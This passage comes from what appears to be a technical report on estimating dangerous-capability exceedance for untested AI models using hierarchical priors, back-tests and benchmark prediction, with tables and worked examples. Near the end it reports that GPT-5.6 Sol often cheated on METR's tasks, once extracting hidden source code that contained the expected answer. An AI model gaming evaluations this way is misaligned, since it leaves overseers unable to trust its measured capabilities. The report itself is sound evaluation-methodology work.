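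Using k − 2 is a compromise between other researchers' proposals of k − 4 and k − 1, which would make the exceedance probability about 11% and 3% respectively. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of the t distribution here an ad hoc modification, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even where such intervals contain the truth about as often as they should on average. The 4% is still a much better figure for a safety case than 0.4%, because it at least accounts for the uncertainty in estimating τ from only five models, but a developer shouldn't present it as accurate to the nearest percentage point.

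The calculation also assumes that the five sampling errors are independent, but all five models attempted the same 100 tasks. If those tasks were easier than usual, all five scores would be too high. Shared error cancels out of the differences between models, so subtracting the full 0.048 removes too much and makes τ too small. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calculate that when two similarly noisy scores have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has only about 70% of the standard deviation it would have if they were independent. Shared error also doesn't average out as models are added, so the average is less certain than it looks.

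If half the sampling variance were shared, τ would be about 0.31, the standard deviation for the target about 0.38, and the bell-curve exceedance probability about 1.5% instead of 0.4%. A developer who has kept the results for each task can avoid the simplification by adding a term for each task's difficulty, but many developers publish only totals. Even specialised methods can have this problem, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) lists unmodelled shared question difficulty among the limitations of its own method.

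### Giving τ a prior of its own

Estimating τ by subtraction can also fail completely. If the five scores had been 26%, 29%, 30%, 32% and 35%, their observed variance would have been 0.025, about half of what sampling error alone should produce. The subtraction would then give a negative number, which the usual formula replaces with zero. Taken literally, a τ of zero means that all models of this kind, including the target, are equally capable. The spread of the prior would shrink to about 0.1, and the exceedance probability would fall almost to zero.

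Estimates of zero are common with so few models. If the true τ were 0.27, a developer testing five models on 100 tasks each would get an estimate of zero about one time in five. A zero shows only that the developer couldn't distinguish the differences between models from noise using that data.

A Bayesian analysis avoids this by giving τ a prior distribution and averaging over all its plausible values. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) review the options for analyses with few studies, mainly those with two to five, in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*. They mostly use the half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. It gives small values of τ roughly equal probability and very large ones almost none. The half-Cauchy has a similar shape near zero but gives very large values much more probability. In 2006, the statistician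 Andrew Gelman recommended the family of distributions it belongs to for problems with few groups. Röver and colleagues advise against an older choice, the inverse-gamma, partly because the results can depend heavily on its exact settings.

Each of these priors has a scale, which sets how large τ is likely to be, and the scale matters more than the family. The best way to judge a scale is to convert it into success rates. The third column of the table does this with the centre fixed at 31%, using the ranges Röver and colleagues calculate for each prior. The last column gives the exceedance probability after the prior for τ is updated with the five scores.

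| Prior for τ | Median τ | 95% range for a model's true rate, before the scores inform τ | Chance that the target is above 50%, after they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 26% to 35% | 0.02% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 13% to 57% | 2.8% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 5% to 80% | 4.4% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | 0.34 | 1% to 93% | 2.2% |

To obtain the last column, a developer calculates the exceedance probability for each possible value of τ and takes a weighted average. Each value's weight is its prior weight multiplied by the likelihood of the five scores given that value. With an average sampling variance of 0.048 and no prior information about μ, this likelihood is proportional to V⁻² × exp(−0.239/V), where V = τ² + 0.048 and 0.239 is half the sum of squares from step 2.

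The half-Cauchy gives a slightly lower exceedance probability than the half-normal with the same median, although it looks much more cautious. Its extra weight is mostly on very large values of τ, which the five scores rule out, and it puts less weight on values around 0.5, which are still consistent with the scores. A developer therefore can't make the estimate conservative just by choosing a heavy-tailed prior. Raising the scale of the half-normal does make it more conservative, and so does using a flat prior, which treats every value of τ as equally likely and gives an exceedance probability of about 6%. Röver and colleagues consider a flat prior overly conservative when there are few studies, and it doesn't work at all with fewer than three.

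The half-normal with scale 0.1 is indefensible here without strong outside evidence, because it assumes before seeing any scores that nearly all models in the class lie within about five points of the class average. Röver and colleagues suggest a scale of 0.5 for a typical medical analysis of log odds ratios, which roughly agrees with the variation found in a large archive of medical reviews. AI models may not vary by the same amount as medical studies, so a developer could build its own evidence by estimating τ for the same class of models on other sets of tasks. Until then, I would start with a scale of 0.5 and report the result for a scale of 1 beside it.

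People who know the models can also check a proposed scale directly. Half of all pairs of models should differ by more than 0.95τ in log-odds, which for a τ of 0.5 is the gap between 31% and 42%. An engineer who has tested many similar models can probably judge whether that is realistic, even without knowing about half-normal distributions. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their standard deviation in log-odds would be 1.81, so a τ near that would mean the models hardly belong in one class.

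### The same method in clinical trials

Statisticians who design clinical trials call a prior built this way a meta-analytic predictive prior. Suppose a company plans to compare a new drug with the standard treatment, which similar patients received in several earlier trials. The statistician converts the response rates in those earlier groups to log-odds, fits the hierarchical model, and calculates the distribution of the log-odds for one more group. This distribution becomes the prior for the new trial's standard-treatment group. Because the prior provides some information about how that group will respond, the company can recruit fewer patients for it.

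The target system corresponds to the trial's new group, and the analogous models correspond to the earlier groups. The steps are otherwise the same, including setting a prior for τ. Röver and colleagues recommend specifying this prior in advance so that nobody can suspect the analyst of adjusting it afterwards. When statisticians doubt that the earlier trials apply, they can use a mixture prior by adding a wide second component.

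Trial statisticians also describe the strength of a prior as an effective sample size, the number of new observations that would provide as much information. Röver and colleagues show that this number cannot exceed (σ₁/τ)², even with unlimited earlier studies of unlimited size, where σ₁ is the standard deviation that a single observation contributes. In log-odds, σ₁ is 1/√(p(1−p)), or about 2.2 at a success rate of 31%. With τ at 0.27, the limit in the running example is about 66 tasks, but if τ is really 0.6, it falls to 13. The developer could then learn no more about the target from testing other models than from running 13 tasks on the target itself.

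Trial designers look for earlier groups that had the same treatment and similar patients, and they try to keep conditions constant, whereas AI developers change the training of each new model to make it perform differently. Higgins and colleagues point out that medical studies aren't a random sample of studies either, since researchers design each one in light of earlier results. In their view, the Bayesian method requires only a judgement that the effects are exchangeable, not random sampling. The method can therefore still apply to AI models, but the developer has to defend that judgement again for every target.

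### Adjusting for training compute

A developer can build a trend with training compute into the hierarchical model itself. If x is the logarithm of training compute and x̄ its average over the tested models, the second level becomes

θᵢ ~ N(μ + β(xᵢ − x̄), τ²)

where β is the slope of the trend. The centre of the prior now depends on the target's own compute, and τ describes how far models stray from the trend line. Only these deviations have to be exchangeable, an assumption that Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability.

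The line is less certain the further it extends from the models used to draw it. The variance of its height at the target's compute is approximately

(τ² + σ²) × [1/k + (x₆ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where σ² is the average sampling variance and k the number of models. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary uncertainty of the average. The second is zero when the target has average compute and grows with the square of its distance from there.

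Suppose that each model in the running example used 1.5 times as much compute as the one before, and that their scores, in order, were 22%, 30%, 27%, 41% and 35%. The fitted slope is 0.18 log-odds per step, or about four percentage points. In the table, τ stays at 0.27 and the prior is a bell curve.

| Target's training compute | Centre | Standard deviation in log-odds | Chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
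| Same as the middle model | 31% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| Same as the largest model (2.25 times the middle) | 39% | 0.38 | 11% |
| About 5 times the middle | 47% | 0.54 | 42% |

Even at the edge of the tested range, the result is very different from the 0.4% a developer would get by ignoring compute. Moving the centre but leaving the spread at 0.31 would give about 7% in the second row, and accounting for the uncertainty of the trend raises this to 11%. Excluding a covariate is therefore as important a choice as excluding a model, and a developer should justify both.

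We kept τ at 0.27 because five scores can easily line up with almost any covariate by chance, and the slope here is only 1.6 times its standard error. Taking the fitted trend at face value would leave a τ of only about 0.08 after the subtraction, because the trend explains so much of the variation. A developer who tried compute, parameters and release date in turn, and kept whichever fitted best, would get a spuriously narrow prior. Five models can probably support at most one covariate, chosen in advance.

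The formula also assumes that the linear trend continues beyond the tested range. It allows for error in the slope, but not for a sudden gain in capability or a new training method. More elaborate methods, such as latent-variable scaling models and matrix completion, use many benchmarks at once, but they also assume that patterns among tested models will hold for new ones.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

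*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for fitting hierarchical models to AI test results, partly as a response to the cost of testing. Some tests of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are so expensive that evaluators have fewer than 20 results, too few for many standard methods. A hierarchical model uses related results together, so an AI system's score on one reasoning benchmark also helps to estimate its ability on another.

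One of their examples compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The analysis uses log-odds and assumes that the two models' overall abilities come from a common distribution, as in the running example. Further levels let each model's ability vary between coding and reasoning, and then between individual benchmarks. The resulting intervals were consistently wider than the conventional standard errors.

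In another example, four models made 11,650 attempts at the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a statistical model in which each task has its own success rate. The pattern supports the earlier warning about repeated runs, because a tenth attempt at a task that a model always fails adds almost no information.

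Evaluators had tested all the models in these examples. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using results from the same family or developer to set a prior, and a developer could extend their structure to an untested target by drawing one more model from the common distribution. But it couldn't safely copy their settings. In the comparison of GPT-4o and Claude, the prior for the spread between models is a half-normal with scale 0.1, which gave 0.02% in the running example. That prior probably did little harm there, because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions, enough data to outweigh it. An untested target has no data of its own, so its exceedance probability depends directly on τ. The GAIA example uses a scale of 0.5, which would be much safer.

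Developers should also be careful with the framework's test for equivalence. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. A model tested on very few tasks has a very wide interval, so it could pass this test against a safe model just because there is little data on it. For a safety case, a developer would do better to calculate the probability that the new model is more capable than the safe one by some stated margin.

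*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, which together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the novices could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. After the main analysis found no significant difference between the groups, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks and used it to predict the effect of AI on a task outside the study. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on such a task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks in the study, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

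The interval for a new task is proportionally only slightly wider than the one for the tasks in the study. Five tasks provide little information about how much the benefit of AI varies between tasks, so the upper limit of 2.62 probably depends a good deal on the model's assumptions about that variation. It is somewhat reassuring that Hong and colleagues got broadly similar pooled estimates from other versions of their model.

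Evaluators don't all accept Bayesian methods. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for scoring language models that allows earlier evidence to be reused "when justified". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses a frequentist approach for its toolkit, though it acknowledges that one of its recommendations favours Bayesian methods. For a model with plenty of test results, the two approaches will usually give similar answers. For an untested target, a frequentist can use the prediction interval of Higgins and colleagues, which needs no prior for τ and gives the 4% in the running example. It still assumes that the models are exchangeable and that their true capabilities follow a bell curve.

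## How well predictions from other models have held up

A developer can check the method as a whole by applying it to models that somebody has since tested, although five scores aren't enough to check the assumptions behind the 4% in the running example. Researchers have done this for many public benchmarks, with fairly good results. They have done it much less for dangerous capabilities, and the results there are less reassuring.

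### How a back-test works

In a back-test, the developer hides a tested model's scores and predicts an interval for each one, using the method it intends to use on the target. It uses only models released before the hidden one, since later models would not have been available at the time. It then checks whether each score falls inside its interval. After repeating this for every model with enough predecessors, it compares the percentage of scores that fell inside their intervals with the intervals' stated coverage. If only 70% of scores fall inside the 95% intervals, the intervals are too narrow.

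The hidden score has its own sampling error, so the interval for it has to be wider than the prior for the model's true capability. The developer adds the score's sampling variance to the variance of the prior, both in log-odds.

Suppose, as in the compute example, that the five models scored 22%, 30%, 27%, 41% and 35%, in order of release. The developer needs about three models to estimate a spread, so it can back-test predictions for the last two. The table uses the five-step calculation from the previous section.

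| Hidden model | Predicted from | Centre | 95% interval for the score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | First three | 26% | 17% to 37% | 41% |
| Fifth | First four | 30% | 16% to 49% | 35% |

The forecast for the fourth model fails. The first three scores give a τ of zero, so the interval is far too narrow, as described in the previous section.

The errors also give a minimum for the spread. If d is the actual log-odds minus the predicted log-odds, the variance of true capability around the forecasts is approximately

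s² = (average of d²) − (average sampling variance)

Here the errors are 0.67 and 0.25. The average of their squares is 0.257, and subtracting 0.050 for sampling leaves 0.207, so s is about 0.45. The developer's stated spread was 0.31. Assuming a bell curve, raising it to 0.45 increases the chance that the target is above 50% from 0.4% to 3.6%. Two errors are too few to measure a spread accurately, but a developer whose past errors imply a larger spread than it stated should use the larger figure, unless it can explain why the target is easier to predict.

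Both models did better than forecast, which is likely whenever models are improving and the forecast ignores the trend. This suggests moving the centre of the prior upward as well as widening its spread. Only underestimates threaten an inability argument, and even if a 95% interval contains 95% of the scores, all the others could be above its upper limit. The developer should therefore count scores above that limit separately.

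Back-tests can't confirm very small probabilities. If 27 forecasts in a row fell inside their intervals, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. To support an exceedance probability of 0.4% from frequencies alone, a developer would need about 750 forecasts with no exceedances. There aren't that many frontier models, and forecasts for models from the same year or company tend to miss together. The far tail of the prior will therefore always depend on an assumed shape.

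### Predicting one public benchmark from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this kind of prediction. They collected published scores for 84 models from 13 developers on 133 benchmarks. Each developer reports only some benchmarks, so only 2,604 of the possible model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) have scores. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

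BenchPress converts percentage scores to log-odds and rescales each benchmark to the same mean and spread. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄ᵦ − x̄) + uₘ·vᵦ

where x̄ is the overall average, x̄ₘ the model's own average and x̄ᵦ the benchmark's average. The last term allows for models that are better at some kinds of task than others. It multiplies two numbers that describe the model by two that describe the benchmark and adds the results.

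Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because that gave the best predictions of hidden scores. They also found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models in parts of the table with no missing scores. The first factor is roughly general capability. The second separates coding and long documents from web research and competition mathematics. If two factors were enough, a model's public scores would largely predict its hazardous capabilities too.

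The complete parts of the table are small, however. One covers 42 models on four benchmarks, and another covers six models on 13 benchmarks. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so it isn't very surprising that two factors explain most of the variation among them. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) examined three other tables and needed two, six and eight factors to explain 90% of the variation. The two-factor table covers 57 subjects of a single knowledge test, while the eight-factor table pools 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Smola also considers an earlier BenchPress table too sparse to estimate the correlations between benchmarks well. A model could therefore be unusually strong at one dangerous skill without its general scores making this obvious.

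In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 points when predicting each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.4 points.

In this test, BenchPress could use data from models released after the one it was predicting, so it isn't a full back-test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only data from models released before the one being predicted. They chose the 27 by release date and number of known scores, before looking at any errors. When they revealed one, five or ten of each model's own scores and predicted the others, the median errors were 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points respectively.

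BenchPress was also fairly good at ranking models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs without ties, it did so 83.8% of the time. The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models requires the new model to score no higher than the comparison model on *every* relevant benchmark. These error rates are high for such a rule, so running the lightweight benchmarks is safer than predicting their scores.

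Another experiment by the same researchers shows how hindsight can spoil a back-test. GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it saw the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it didn't. The names are legitimate evidence for a forecast, but GPT-5.5 may also have remembered published scores. A developer's staff have the same problem when they reconstruct a forecast for a model whose results they already know, so they should settle on the method before choosing which models' results to hide.

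### What the median errors leave out

The figure of 2.57 points understates the prediction error because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. This has a large effect on models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so after ten are revealed, its errors are ten zeros and 11 real errors, and the median is the smallest real error. Its reported error of 0.5 points is therefore close to the error of BenchPress's best prediction for the model and is a poor guide to the typical error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so ten zeros affect the median much less, and its reported error is 5.7 points.

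The table groups the 27 models by number of known scores, which makes the effect clear. Each figure is the median of the errors that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report for the models in that group.

| Known scores per model | Models | 1 score revealed | 5 revealed | 10 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 28 | 10 | 9.3 points | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 30 to 39 | 7 | 8.6 points | 5.5 points | 3.6 points |
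| 40 to 79 | 10 | 9.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

With one score revealed, the groups have similar errors, so the models with few scores probably aren't much easier to predict. The large gap with ten scores revealed comes mostly from the zeros. A realistic median error after ten scores is at least 4 points, since even the last row includes some zeros. The improvement from one score to five is real but slightly smaller than it appears in the overall figures.

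A median also doesn't measure how large the errors above it are, and an exceedance probability depends on those errors. If errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be 1.48 times the median error, or 6.9 points for a median of 4.6. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also give the widths of their 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. To check whether the errors follow a bell curve, the last column of the table shows the standard deviation that a bell curve would need to match each width.

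| Interval | Distance from the prediction to each end | Matching standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (from the median error) | 4.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 80% | 9.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 90% | 13.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 95% | 17.7 points | 9.0 points |

If the errors followed a bell curve, the last column would be constant. It rises by almost a third, so large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve with the same median error. The comparison is rough because BenchPress gives wider intervals to predictions that look less reliable. Even so, a developer who uses a published median error to set the spread will probably make it too narrow, and the mistake will be larger further into the tail.

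BenchPress bases its intervals on past errors. It first gives each prediction a risk score, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how much relevant data the table contains. It then finds the multiple of the risk score that covered 90% of errors on other hidden scores and applies it to the new prediction. This works well if the new prediction resembles the old ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of hidden scores. But they chose those scores at random from the table, so the result doesn't show that a 90% interval would contain 90% of the scores of a model released next year.

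In the same experiment, when BenchPress had only five other models' scores on a benchmark, the median width of its 80% intervals was 32 points. With 20 models, it fell to 23 points. In the running example, which also uses five models, the Student's t method gives an 80% interval of 21% to 42% for the target's true success rate. That interval is only 21 points wide, even though BenchPress had more information, including the hidden models' scores on other benchmarks. A narrower interval may be justified because BenchPress's models vary much more in capability than five carefully chosen relatives would, but the developer should be able to support it with its own back-tests.

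None of these tests covers a new model with no scores. BenchPress estimates a model's general level from that model's scores, and without any it can do little better than predict the benchmark's average. The closest available figure is from the main test, where predicting the average gave a median error of 10 points. The error would probably be larger for a new flagship, because the average in that test included later models, and an average of only earlier models would tend to underestimate the flagship's score.

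A finished model that nobody has run on the hazardous tasks usually has scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the results for five or ten revealed scores are relevant to it. A planned model has no scores yet, which is a good reason to test smaller versions first, as OpenAI did before its largest run.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller relatives

Developers often want to predict the performance of a model larger than any they have tested. Traditional scaling laws relate performance to a model's size and training data, usually using a series of models trained for the purpose. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed *observational* scaling laws, which use published results for existing models instead. They summarised each model's standard benchmark scores as a few measures of capability and related these to training compute separately for each model family. They then used the capability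 measures to predict other abilities.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted observational scaling laws to their table and got a median error of 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. They point out that the comparison favours BenchPress, because observational scaling laws need a set of benchmarks that nearly every model has taken. They also consider observational scaling laws better for predicting a model stronger than all those tested, which is usually what a developer planning a new flagship needs to do.

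Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, developed the idea further and added intervals. For model i in family l, they write

θᵢ = αₗ + βᵀxᵢ

Here θᵢ is a list of four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. The vector xᵢ contains the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of its number of training tokens, and the product of these two logarithms. The coefficients β describe how each skill grows with these resources and are the same for every family. The family effect αₗ captures everything else that a family's models share, such as architecture and data quality. Cai and colleagues treat it as a draw from a normal distribution, so families have much the same role here as individual models do in the previous section's hierarchical model.

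Each benchmark depends on the four skills in different proportions. The expected score allows for guessing, so it can't fall below 25% on a test with four answer options. The actual score varies around the expected score according to a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%.

To make an interval for a model that nobody has evaluated, Cai and colleagues repeat three steps many times:

1. They draw plausible values for the coefficients and other parameters, to reflect uncertainty about the fitted model.
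2. They draw a plausible family effect, given the scores of the family's tested members.
3. They draw a benchmark score from the beta distribution for a model of the target's size and training data.

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the simulated scores. Its width reflects both uncertainty about the fitted relationships and the variation that would remain if they were known exactly. Cai and colleagues found that that variation accounts for most of the width. Testing more models would therefore narrow the interval only slightly, just as it can't reduce the spread below τ in the running example.

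The statistical model was fitted to 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, and tested on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Gemma 2 9B. Each test excluded the language model being predicted and any same-sized models derived from it, but kept its smaller relatives. "Nearly all" of the 95% intervals contained the observed score. That is encouraging, but ten models and 12 benchmarks give at most 120 intervals, and "nearly all" could mean 90% or 99%. That difference matters when calculating the chance of exceeding a threshold. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but much wider on GPQA, which consists of science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Performance on these two did not rise steadily with model size.

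Every test model had at least one smaller relative in the data, from which Cai and colleagues could learn a good deal about the family effect. For the first model of a new family, step 2 would have to draw from the whole population of families, and the intervals would be wider. The test therefore supports predicting a 70-billion-parameter model from its 8-billion-parameter sibling, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for a new architecture or training recipe.

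Cai and colleagues treat Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. In one comparison, the chat versions of Yi-1.5 were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions but differed little in the other three skills. Under this definition, a flagship model with a new kind of post-training would start a new family, even if its developer had tested the base model thoroughly. An inability argument has to cover fine-tuned versions too, so a developer using this method would need results for some related fine-tuned models.

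### Missed forecasts at the frontier

These tests mostly concern ordinary abilities, and many of the models were well behind the frontier at the time. Forecasts of leading models' most advanced abilities have sometimes been much too low. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two new models had "substantially exceeded both" of the trends it had been tracking in AI cyber capabilities.

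Expert forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already released in December 2025, has scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. Results can differ between problem sets, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is 1.1 in log-odds, more than three times the spread of 0.31 in the running example.

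Overall capability has been easier to forecast than particular abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and the frontier score on that index has stayed close to its trend. Because the index averages over many tasks, a jump in one area moves it only a little and may be offset by slow progress elsewhere. A safety case usually concerns one dangerous ability, so there is no such averaging. A developer that bases its spread on the errors in forecasting a general index will therefore make it too narrow.

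These forecasts used a trend or expert judgement rather than a prior built from similar models, so they don't directly measure how well the method in the running example works. But a developer who adjusts the centre of the prior for training compute also relies on a trend, and could have been surprised in the same way.

### Whether the errors carry over to hazardous tasks

Predictions for hazardous tasks might have similar errors, because many of these tasks draw on ordinary skills such as programming and scientific reasoning, and general capability accounts for much of the difference between models on public tests. But hazardous tasks have most of the features that made BenchPress less accurate.

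Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on the accuracy of predictions and found clear evidence for eight. Predictions were worse for benchmarks on which models' scores varied widely, benchmarks with few scores, and benchmarks that no other benchmark closely tracked. They were also worse for models that had few scores of their own or no close match among the other models, and they were worse when the models used for prediction were older. Reasoning models and models that were stronger overall were easier to predict.

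The last of these findings is encouraging for developers of frontier models, but most of the others are not. Few models have results on a private test of virology skills, for example, and those results usually come from one developer. There may also be no public test that closely tracks the private one. A new flagship model often has no close match among the tested models. Prediction errors on public benchmarks are therefore more useful as a minimum for the error to expect on hazardous tasks than as an estimate of it.

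Removing all other models by the same developer made no clear difference to the predictions. This suggests that models with a similar pattern of strengths may be better evidence than models that merely share a developer. The evidence isn't strong, though, because one of the two tests only narrowly missed the researchers' cutoff for a clear effect. The result matters for the earlier choice of reference class because the class containing only the target company's models gave the highest exceedance probability.

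Predictability also varies widely between benchmarks. For the typical benchmark, the correlation with its closest match was 0.97, although some of these correlations come from as few as five models. The lowest was 0.62, for a suite of safety tests. That result fits the earlier point that similar models predict propensity less well than capability. An average error across all 133 benchmarks would not show it.

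A developer can convert published errors into log-odds to see what they would imply for its own case. At a success rate of 31%, a standard deviation of one percentage point is about 0.047 in log-odds. The table applies this conversion to the running example, using a bell curve centred at 31% in every row. The three BenchPress rows use the median error multiplied by 1.48 as the standard deviation.

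| Source of the spread | Standard deviation in log-odds | Chance that the target is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The five scores alone | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| The two back-tests in the running example | 0.45 | 3.6% |
| BenchPress, half the model's other scores known | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| BenchPress, one of the model's scores known | 0.64 | 10% |
| The benchmark's average, none of the model's scores known | 0.70 | 12% |

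The BenchPress rows are only a guide. Their errors include sampling error in the hidden scores, which makes the spread slightly too large, and they come from a much more varied group of models. On the other hand, the bell curve understates the tail, and hazardous tasks are probably harder to predict. The developer's figure of 0.31 is about as small as the error BenchPress achieved using half of a model's scores. For a target with no scores of its own, a reviewer should ask for strong evidence that predictions from five related models can be as accurate.

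The best evidence would be a back-test on the hazardous tasks. A developer that has kept its older models can run them on the current tasks without waiting for new releases, and predict each model's score from those of its predecessors. It should give the older models the same tools, time and fine-tuning as the target would get, because a model that scores below its ability can make an accurate forecast look too high. Very old models may solve none of the tasks and so reveal little about the spread, but two or three recent ones could show whether the developer's forecasts have tended to be too low.

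## Widening the spread for what the analogous models do not show

The between-model spread τ covers only the ways in which the tested models differed from one another. If all five models in the running example had the same tools and computing budget, the developer can't estimate from their scores what better tools or a larger budget would add, or what effect a training method used only on the target would have. Testing more models under the same conditions wouldn't help, so the developer has to estimate these effects from other evidence and decide how each one changes the prior.

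If the evidence shows whether a difference from the analogous models raises or lowers capability, the developer should shift the centre of the prior in that direction. If the size of the effect is uncertain, the developer should also widen the spread. For differences that will probably have little effect but could occasionally have a large one, the developer should make the upper tail heavier.

| Difference | Change to the prior | Useful evidence |
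|---|---|---|
| Stronger elicitation after release | Upward shift and widening | Tested models run again with larger budgets or better prompts |
| New tools | Upward shift and widening, or a heavier upper tail if no tested model has used the tools | A tested model run with and without the tools |
| New training method | Heavier upper tail | Smaller models trained with the same method |
| Target beyond the tested range | Widening, and a heavier upper tail in case the trend breaks | Past breaks in the trend |
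| Analogous models that under-performed in their tests | Upward shift and widening | Transcripts of failed attempts, and repeat runs |

METR applied a similar list to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain severe risks, including the automation of AI research. METR judged that this finding applied to the new model because it involved "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are a model's means of acting, such as its tools. A developer that can't say the same of its own target model should adjust the prior. METR also tested the new model, so it didn't rely on the comparison alone.

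A target can be beyond the range of the tests as well as that of the tested models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, so the results put only a weak upper limit on what the two models could do. AISI also couldn't tell whether the models' break from its earlier trend was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress. A single bell curve around the old trend would describe that uncertainty poorly.

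### How much the method of measurement can matter

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model remembers between steps. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

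With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is just as striking at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
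|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the difference between the two harnesses is about 3.7 in log-odds, or 12 times the spread of 0.31 in the running example. That exaggerates the practical difference, because log-odds stretch the scale near 100% and the benchmark also gives credit for using few actions. But even a small fraction of that difference would take the target over the threshold. The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the other, so a developer can't measure the two effects separately and add them.

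ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it run code. Astra wrote search algorithms and planners, and sometimes small software libraries for a single game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and a developer should treat the scores of analogous models the same way.

Mixing harnesses can distort a comparison between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra's best score was 62.7%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. OpenAI published this after Sol's low scores had appeared,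 so anyone who had already used those scores to set a prior for a later model would have set it too low.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

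| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. It allows for error under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule, and it contains neither of the other two estimates. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. So even though METR had tested Sol, its conclusion depended partly on evidence from other models.

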